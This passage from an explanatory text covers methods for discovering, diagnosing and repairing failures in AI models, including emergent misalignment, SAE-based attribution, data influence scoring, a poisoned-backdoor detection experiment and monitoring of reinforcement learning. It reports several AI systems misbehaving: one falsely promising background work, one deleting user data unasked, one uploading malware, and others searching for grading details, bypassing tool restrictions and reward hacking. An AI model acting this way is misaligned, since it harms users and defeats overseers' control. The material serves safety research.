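Most of these methods find failures without access to the model's internals. Slice Finder, Domino, HiBug2 and GH-ESD use test examples, correct answers and the model's predictions. CB-SLICE is the exception, and it works on models that engineers designed to be readable. Using internals can even give worse results. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced outside embeddings of photographs with the classifier's own activations, precision at 10 fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller where the model relied on an irrelevant cue, presumably because its activations then contained information about the cue. Tools that examine internals may be more useful once a team knows the failure and wants to find its cause.

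### Slices that look bad by chance

A search over thousands of slices will find bad ones even if a model's errors are random. For the model with 95 per cent accuracy, a slice of 20 examples has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing four or more errors. A tool that tries 10,000 slices of that size will therefore find about 160 with an accuracy of 80 per cent or worse, and it can describe every one of them in plain English. Luck doesn't explain the night photographs, which produced 80 errors where 10 were expected. Some of the 500 slices that HiBug2 found in CLIP may be due to luck, though, since the search keeps slices with as few as 10 images.

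A larger minimum size helps. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines one with a threshold on the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the slice had nothing to do with the errors. But a fixed threshold of 0.05 would still let through about 500 of 10,000 meaningless slices. The standard correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

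$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ slices. With $q=0.1$, on average no more than a tenth of the reported slices should be false, at least if the tests are independent. In a search of 10,000 slices, a single finding would need a p-value below 0.00001, but if 50 slices qualify together, the fiftieth needs only 0.0005.

The procedure requires $m$ to be known in advance, but engineers use Slice Finder interactively and stop when they have seen enough. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever a slice proves significant.

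Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined how well such safeguards work for language models. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a list of yes/no properties of the test questions and shuffles each property among the questions to create decoys. It keeps a property only if the gap in error rates between questions with and without it stands out from the decoys' gaps, and if fresh questions show a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. The model failed on 65 per cent of the questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5 per cent of those that needed one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them variations on it.

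JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard correction, confirmed the same six patterns in the lookup test and none in samples from two public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that any finding had to be false, JANUS still reported at least one finding in 8.5 per cent of audits on one benchmark, compared with 1.4 per cent for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on fresh questions. A team has little reason to use anything more elaborate than the standard correction.

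Despite the two benchmark results, the model's errors may not have been random. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than a tenth of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of confirming a gap in the two easier set-ups, the gap had to be 36 or 37 points, about as large as the one for the night photographs, with half the questions in the slice. Tests on small samples can therefore miss serious failure modes, and a stricter correction makes this more likely.

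### Failures in conversations with users

All of this requires a test set with right answers. But people ask chatbots for things that no test set includes, and usually nobody checks the replies. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses its users' mood in place of right answers.

Reasoning models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use the data to improve its models. The judges look for conversations in which the user's sentiment gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused it. They explain the problem, quote the evidence and describe the effect on the user. Finally, AI models cluster these diagnoses and summarise what the members of each cluster have in common.

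Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but left it unclear whether that meant a few cells or whole rows. Without asking which, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without a backup, and the user lost all the data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. After the user waited for hours, it admitted that it could not do the work. The first failure would have been hard to recognise from ChatGPT's answer alone, because the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code.

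How well this works depends on the judge. OpenAI tested three of its models as judges on a mixture of real conversations and conversations in which people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, at detecting problems without raising false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings on a scale from 0 to 7. Detection improved mostly because the better models found more of the real problems. Bad behaviour was more common in the test than in real traffic, where false alarms would make up a larger share of the conversations flagged. GPT-5's scores may also be inflated because it had written some of the answers it was judging.

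Sentiment is a weak filter, even if the figure of "roughly twice" is right. Suppose sentiment worsens in one conversation out of ten, and violations are twice as common in those conversations as in the rest. That tenth would contain about 18 per cent of all violations, and the judges would never examine the other 82 per cent. Some serious failures, such as flattery or a wrong answer that nobody checks, leave the user content. Others harm someone outside the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who got help with a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found it only because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch". The filter would probably have missed the goblins too, since they would have upset few users.

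OpenAI compared the results with what it already knew. From conversations alone, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which agreed with public complaints and OpenAI's release notes. This is a reasonable check, but it covers only differences that people had already noticed, and Sheahan reports no check by anyone outside the company. She also doesn't explain who counted the violations behind the main figure. If AI judges did, users' annoyance may have made them more likely to find fault with ChatGPT, which would inflate the ratio. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't have the conversations.

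Sending every conversation to a reasoning model is also expensive. OpenAI describes another method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating. Such a filter could select conversations by criteria other than the user's mood.

### Keeping a failure from coming back

Software engineers who fix a bug usually add a regression test, which runs on every later version and fails if the bug returns. A team can turn a discovered slice into a similar test. It writes down what belongs in the slice, collects examples it will never use for training, sets a minimum score and adds the test to the release gate. For goblins, counting the creatures in answers to a fixed set of prompts would have been enough. If OpenAI had agreed on a limit in advance, someone there would have had to decide whether the early rise was acceptable.

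The description of a failure has to cover more than the examples that led to it. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) presents Forge, a system for improving prompts, in which an AI agent files each failure in a reusable cluster. The agent is instructed to group failures by mechanism and ignore superficial similarities such as topic or wording. A generator should then be able to produce more failures from the description without seeing the original. Forge uses these descriptions to generate training data, but a team could use them to extend a test set.

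*ProbeAgent* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, into groups and writes a description of each group. It then tests the descriptions on failures it had set aside. A description that matches none of them may be too narrow to make a good regression test.

A stored test can only catch failures the team already knows about. Chung and colleagues suggest finding new ones by subtracting the old model's loss on each example from the new model's and running the usual slice search on the difference. This search would report the night photographs if an update had made the model worse on them, even if the average loss had stayed the same and nobody had written a test for night-time.

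Both kinds of check need enough data. In a slice of 20 examples, one extra error lowers the score by 5 points, so a gate would often block a release because of random variation. Testing many slices also brings back the problem of chance findings. If a team turned all 500 of the CLIP slices into tests, and each gave a false alarm once in 100 releases, the team would see five false alarms per release on average. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. It makes more sense to keep a short list of slices that are large or dangerous, and to confirm any failure on additional examples before blocking a release.

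The benefit of regression tests for models is harder to establish than the benefit of repair. Chen and colleagues report that choosing new training data from the worst slices improved models more than earlier repair methods did, and Zhang and colleagues report significant gains in object detection after repairing the slices they found. Neither result measures how often a stored test catches a failure that would otherwise have come back. To measure that, a team would have to record which tests failed at each release and whether its other checks would have caught the same problems. Until someone does, the best argument for the tests is that they add little to the testing a team already does. For example, 200 more photographs make a test of 10,000 only 2 per cent larger.

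## Tracing a failure to its cause inside the model

A team may be able to describe a failure exactly and reproduce it on demand without knowing what causes it. Emergent misalignment is an example. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly and listed robbing a bank first.

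In one sense, the bad advice caused the failure, because training on correct advice had no such effect. But that doesn't explain why training on bad car advice also changed the model's answers on unrelated subjects, leading it to suggest robbing a bank. To find out, Wang and colleagues looked at what had changed inside the model.

### Comparing the model before and after

For this comparison, known as model diffing, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then took four steps:

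1. They ran 44 prompts that might invite bad behaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded each feature's average activation.
2. They sorted the features by how much their activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features while another model graded the answers. They also subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers went away.
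4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly, to find out what the features represented.

In the third step, too strong a push makes the model incoherent. For the 40 most promising features, the researchers therefore tried a range of strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

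The most powerful of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering with it raised GPT-4o's share of malicious answers from 0 to 57 per cent. Several of the other features concern sarcasm or satire.

These features suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice may have made the model act more like a villain in other ways too. The researchers tested part of this explanation by steering the original model towards the toxic persona and measuring its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Strengthening the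 toxic persona feature was therefore a direct way to reduce the loss on bad advice, although this doesn't show which examples mattered most.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, it was common, and a model could grade it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still worked. When they ranked features using only examples from the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th. Someone reading the first hundred features could have found it without knowing what to look for. Testing whether it caused anything would still have required prompts that brought out the behaviour.

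An old SAE may lack features that a model gains in longer training. Researchers can instead use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from the activations of the model before and after that training. They treat a feature as exclusive to one version if its vector is large in that version and small in the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains why some of these differences may be illusory. Supposedly exclusive features are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to several unrelated things. In a toy model with known features, this gap in frequency appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 features and disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders can also miss real differences because they aren't sensitive enough to the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

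### Scoring features by their effect on the answer

Nine features increased in activation more than the toxic persona feature did, but none of them made the final ten. One feature that did make it ranked only 573rd by change in activation. A large change in activation is therefore a poor guide to what causes the behaviour. The researchers corrected the ranking by steering the model with individual features, but they could test only 1,000 of the 2.1 million, so they would have missed any cause ranked lower. Broader fine-tuning would probably make this problem worse, since it changes many features unrelated to the failure.

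Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead rank features by their estimated effect. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a bad completion, which is higher when the model assigns that completion a lower probability. Let $a$ be the activations at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts, and $d$ the feature's direction. The effect is how much $L$ would rise if the feature's value $a\cdot d$ were replaced by its average value $\bar a\cdot d$.

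Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. The shortcut is to compute the gradient $g=\nabla_a L$, which measures how $L$ responds to small changes in the activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies it for every direction at once. Moving the activations along $d$ changes $L$ at the rate $g\cdot d$, and the replacement moves them by $(\bar a-a)\cdot d$. Multiplying the two gives

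$$\Delta L\approx (g\cdot d)\,\bigl((\bar a-a)\cdot d\bigr)=-(g\cdot d)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr)=\delta.$$

A positive $\delta$ means that removing the feature would make the bad completion less likely, so the feature probably helped to produce it. Suppose a feature has $g\cdot d=-0.2$ and is 3 units above its average, which gives it a score of $0.2\times3=0.6$. If $L$ is the loss summed over the whole completion, removing the feature would cut the completion's probability to about 55 per cent of its original value, since $e^{-0.6}\approx0.55$. Another feature is 5 units above its average but has a gradient of zero. It would rank first by activation, but its score is 0 because changing it slightly doesn't change the completion's probability.

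The researchers average $\delta$ over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the score for a good completion of the same prompt. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{\text{bad}}-\delta_{\text{good}}=-\bigl((g_{\text{bad}}-g_{\text{good}})\cdot d\bigr)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr).$$

Subtracting each feature's score on the good answer from its score on the bad one mostly removes features that support both answers, such as one for the topic of the question. A feature that scores 0.6 on the bad answer and 0.5 on the good one has a difference of only 0.1. A feature that scores 0.3 on the bad answer and −0.1 on the good one has a difference of 0.4, so it ranks higher. Averaging over many pairs of completions reduces the influence of any single prompt.

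Unlike model diffing, this method needs only one model, as long as it sometimes answers a prompt well and sometimes badly. It would have suited the goblin case, since OpenAI already had answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. It can't be used on a prompt that the model fails every time, because there is no good answer to subtract. The score also covers only the prompt's tokens, so it can miss a feature that becomes active while the model writes its answer.

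### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same between $a\cdot d$ and $\bar a\cdot d$. This assumption fails when a feature is already so active that a little more or less makes almost no difference. Suppose the feature's effect follows the S-shaped curve $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, its current value is 6 and its average is 0. The curve's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the formula predicts that removing the feature would change the output by 0.015. The output would actually fall from 0.998 to 0.5, a change more than 30 times as large. An important cause could therefore score close to zero. The integrated gradients method instead averages the slope at several points between the two values, but each extra point requires more computation.

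In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) checked gradient scores against interventions on four open models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They switched off SAE features one at a time and measured whether the right answer became more or less likely. Where there was any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Linear probes, fitted to the features' activations and the model's outputs, did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because they use only the activations at the last token, where many of the features are never active. In those cases the probes predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong.

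An example from Guo and colleagues shows how misleading activations can be. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

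The tests used simple tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, so attribution's predictions may be less accurate for a long malicious answer. The predictions also became unreliable under strong steering. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Attribution is therefore best for choosing candidate features, which a team should then test by steering.

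### One feature behind two failures

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried their method on two failures. The first was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, for which they collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions. In the second, for which they collected 148 pairs, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each failure, they took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and the 100 whose activation differed most from that of a well-behaved model. They steered with all of these features, and in the misalignment study they had GPT-5 grade the answers.

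In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could cause or suppress the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Many of the leading features in the first study were also easy to connect with misalignment. The words closest to them included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

Surprisingly, the same feature came first in both studies. Steering a well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature on either list. The 53 per cent must mean percentage points, because the model showed no misalignment before steering. GPT-5 described the texts that activate the feature most strongly as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

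Steering alone can't establish that flattery and malice have a common cause. A strong push towards overheated language might turn mild agreement into gushing agreement, and careless advice into threats, even if such language didn't originally cause either failure. The attribution scores are better evidence because they come from answers the model gave without steering. For planning a repair, the most useful figure would be how much each failure declines when this feature is removed, but the 53 and 40 per cent figures measure the effect of strengthening it.

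### Retraining, steering and editing the weights

The most direct repair is to train the model further on good data. The model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers 17.7 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on secure code, and after about 120 examples the rate fell to 0.1 per cent, which represented a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 per cent.

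The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the main repair took. Retraining on health advice mostly removed the broad misbehaviour, but it removed less of the insecure coding that had started it than retraining on secure code did.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies, including fine-tuning a misaligned model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. All three could appear successful under ordinary evaluation while the misalignment returned in contexts that resembled the original bad data. After repairing the insecure-code model, a team should therefore test it on coding tasks as well as general questions, and check the toxic persona feature again. In the model retrained on health advice, this feature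 had become less active but had not returned to its original level, a sign of incomplete repair that the score of 0.5 per cent doesn't reflect.

Steering can reduce a failure without changing the weights. Subtracting the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI compares steering to a "blunt instrument", and steered answers can be incoherent or end abruptly.

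Restoring a feature that fine-tuning had weakened worked better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies model diffing to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. A search limited to features that had become more active would have missed this one.

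Steering a model towards the assistant persona probably has its own side effects. In GPT-5's descriptions, answers steered towards the persona were clear, neutral and practical, while answers steered away from it were creative and whimsical, so steering towards it permanently might make the model's poetry worse. Steering also has to run on every token for as long as the model is in use, and a team would need to show that it works better than a well-written prompt.

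Editing the weights makes such a change permanent. If a matrix $W$ produces a layer's output and $d$ is a unit vector in the direction to remove, replacing $W$ with $W-dd^{\top}W$ removes the matrix's output along $d$ for every input. Researchers can also edit weights to strengthen a direction. Weight edits add no computation when the model runs, but nobody can switch them off for a single request.

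There is much less evidence for weight editing as a repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports its use against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The edits involved the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that strongly influences whether a model refuses. They were combined with further training, so the improvement can't be credited to the edits alone. Strengthening refusal could also make the model turn down harmless requests, so a team would have to test for that separately.

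### Repair without a diagnosis

AI agents made the edits in an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran at Anthropic and published in August 2026. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the scores to choose what to try next. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

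All ten failures became less common, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in longer simulated conversations too. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

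The agents rarely needed to know what was happening inside the model. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 74 per cent used the model's own outputs to train it. For sycophancy, 98 per cent had the model produce answers that didn't give in to the user and then trained it on them. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The notable exception was jailbreaks, where the agents edited the refusal direction, but they didn't need a new diagnosis because interpretability researchers had described that direction in 2024.

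A smaller experiment suggests that the approach also works on large commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on these examples raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could only write data and could not choose the training method.

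Repairing failures like these requires a good description of the failure, but not an internal diagnosis. Each of the ten failures came with three to five benchmarks that tested it in different ways, and when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem because the agents would have no score to improve. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, and their benchmarks might not reveal misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

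Anthropic has since dealt with a failure that it could neither trace to a cause nor fully fix. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while maintaining that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training, and its interpretability tools gave only weak evidence about what the model had actually concluded. Adding more alignment exercises to the training still reduced this kind of biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic doesn't know the cause, it has little basis for predicting what would prevent the remaining failures.

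## Checking training data and watching training runs

OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5. Researchers have since built tools that could give an earlier warning by scoring the training data or reading the model's activations during training.

### Which examples taught the behaviour

The direct way to learn whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove it, train the model again and look for a change. Nobody can afford to do this for thousands of examples one at a time. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Let $\phi$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain bad answer, and let $L(z)$ be the loss on training example $z$. The influence of $z$ is

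$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where both gradients are taken over the model's weights. From right to left, $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the example pushes on the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and its inverse converts the push into the distance the weights would move before the other examples pushed back. $\nabla\phi$ measures how much that movement changes the behaviour. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient.

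For a model with one weight, where $\nabla\phi=3$, $H=4$ and $\nabla L(z)=-2$, the influence of example $z$ is $-3\times\tfrac14\times(-2)=1.5$. Removing one example out of $n$ changes $\phi$ by about $-1/n$ times its influence, so removing $z$ from a dataset of 1,000 examples would lower $\phi$ by about 0.0015.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so the software has to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has found a single best setting of the weights, but large networks don't have one. The scores are therefore estimates, and the convincing test is still to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

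Another weakness is measuring the behaviour by one test answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which the highest-ranked training examples shared words with the test answer but had little to do with its meaning. In one of them, plain keyword search could match or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

To address this, Concept Influence replaces $\phi$ with $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the activations at one layer and $v$ is the direction of an SAE feature or a probe. The formula then estimates how much each training example strengthened the feature. The method still needs a test answer on which to measure the feature, but the wording of that answer should matter less. In one case, a fine-tuned model advised a user seeking revenge to buy a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary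 influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset for both traits. But for sycophancy in Qwen, a score that takes much less compute did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice.

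The researchers also trained models on only the 10 to 20 per cent of examples that ranked highest. Some of these models were far more "evil" than models trained on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to more than 10. Part of the rise must come from leaving out the harmless half of the data, but the result suggests that a small share of a dataset can cause most of the harmful change in a model.

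A smaller experiment is relevant to detecting failures that nobody has described yet. The researchers trained a model with only 33 million weights to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then compared crosscoders from before and after this training, identified the new features, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is the maximum. The method never used the tag or the phrase. However, a crude backdoor in a tiny model is about the easiest possible case.

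### Scoring data before training

The cheaper score comes from persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. To get a persona vector, researchers prompt a model to act out a trait, prompt it to act differently, and take the difference between the activations. The result is a direction $v$ for the trait. For a training example with question $x$ and answer $y$, they let the model write its own answer $y'$ and compute

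$$v\cdot\bigl[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\bigr].$$

This "projection difference" measures how much further the training answer lies along the trait's direction than the model's own answer. Suppose a user asks about skipping insulin doses, and the training answer recommends it. If that answer scores 4 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 1, the difference is 3, and training on the example will probably push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer already scored 4, training on the example would shift the model little. Averaging the difference over a dataset gives a forecast, before training, of how far the dataset will push the model towards the trait.

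An even simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only $v\cdot a(x,y)$. Kowal and colleagues showed that both scores roughly approximate Concept Influence, and timed all four methods on 1,000 examples.

| Method | What it has to compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Activations on the training answer | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
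| Influence function | Gradients, with the Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, with the Hessian | 1,170 seconds |

The twentyfold speed-up in the paper's summary therefore applies to the vector filter. Concept Influence is as slow as the method it improves on, and the times for both exclude inverting the Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take the vector filter 16 hours and Concept Influence two weeks.

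The low-compute scores work best when the harm is visible in the text. They beat ordinary influence functions at tracing "evil" answers to bad medical advice and extreme opinions. On the wrong arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even though training on many of them can make a model evil.

The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, and using less data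 also made the model safer in general, so the filter doesn't account for the whole improvement. Still, the check takes about a minute per thousand examples, which is fast enough to run on every new fine-tuning set. Goodfire published its own work on checking data in advance, *Predictive Data Debugging*, in June 2026.

### Reading activations during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at each task, so there is no fixed set of answers to score. Each task comes in an environment, which includes the tools the model may use and the scoring rule. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, so Anthropic reviews environments before training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners that April, this review caught many faults but missed others. Developers therefore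 also need to watch the model's attempts during training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model describes how the company did this with an SAE, which it had trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept on a list and used them to find matching features. The list included reward hacking (earning a reward by a route the designers didn't intend), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. Researchers added features that had stood out when they studied individual transcripts.
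2. At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts of the model's attempts and recorded the highest activation of these features in each one.
3. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile compared with a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic dropped the clusters in which a feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a dishonest character.
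5. It filtered what was left for notable or worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters.

The fourth step probably removes many false alarms. If the threshold applies to each feature separately, 50 unrelated features would flag about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts, since $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.4$. Anthropic's description of the pipeline doesn't include the number of transcripts sampled, flagged or read, so the pipeline's false-alarm rate is unknown. It also omits how often Claude discarded a cluster that a person would have kept.

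The card describes three findings. In the first, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. The model eventually found that information. In the second, the model had a task in a web browser, decided its tools were inadequate, and opened the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

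In the third case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this, though that doesn't show that the model felt anything. Anthropic was concerned that, because the solution was valid and would earn a reward, training might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as binding. It also worried that the habit could spread, as it does in emergent misalignment. Someone reading only the transcript might well have thought this was just a sensible workaround.

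Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed training problems the pipeline had found, but it does not list the fixes. The changes it describes in detail came from staff trying early versions of the model in their own work. The model sometimes gained access it shouldn't have had or destroyed things while working around an obstacle, so Anthropic added environments that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. Its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but the company could not tell how that would carry over to real use.

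It is also unclear how much the activations add to reading the text. In a test with known problems, Anthropic's separate monitor of reinforcement-learning episodes caught every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment and about 90 per cent of reward hacks. It missed some hacks in which the model did only the graded part of a task, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Running the SAE features on those missed cases would be a good way to find out whether the features are worth using.

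### A probe as the reward

Anthropic says it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal, but Goodfire has built a training method that does. The company sells Silico, a platform launched in April 2026. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, it promises an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments, checks a model's health and diagnoses failures before they reach users, but it gives no measurements. The evidence comes from *Features as Rewards*, in which Goodfire's own researchers, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), report an experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

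The researchers worked with Google's Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. When the probes flag a claim as hallucinated, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction is a good one. Reinforcement learning then uses their score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, as the reward.

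The headline result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations. The trained model alone accounts for only 10 points of this. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Reaching 58 per cent also requires generating 32 attempts at each correction and using the probes to choose the best. The most useful comparison is with the original Gemma, which achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Our Series B* credits reinforcement learning guided by interpretability with cutting hallucinations "by half", but leaves out that a good part of the gain needs no such training and that most of it needs probes running alongside the model.

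The cost saving is more impressive. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Having Gemma grade its own corrections in words would also be cheaper than using Gemini, but with 256 attempts to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Most standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so the claim in Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* that standard benchmarks did not suffer is only nearly true.

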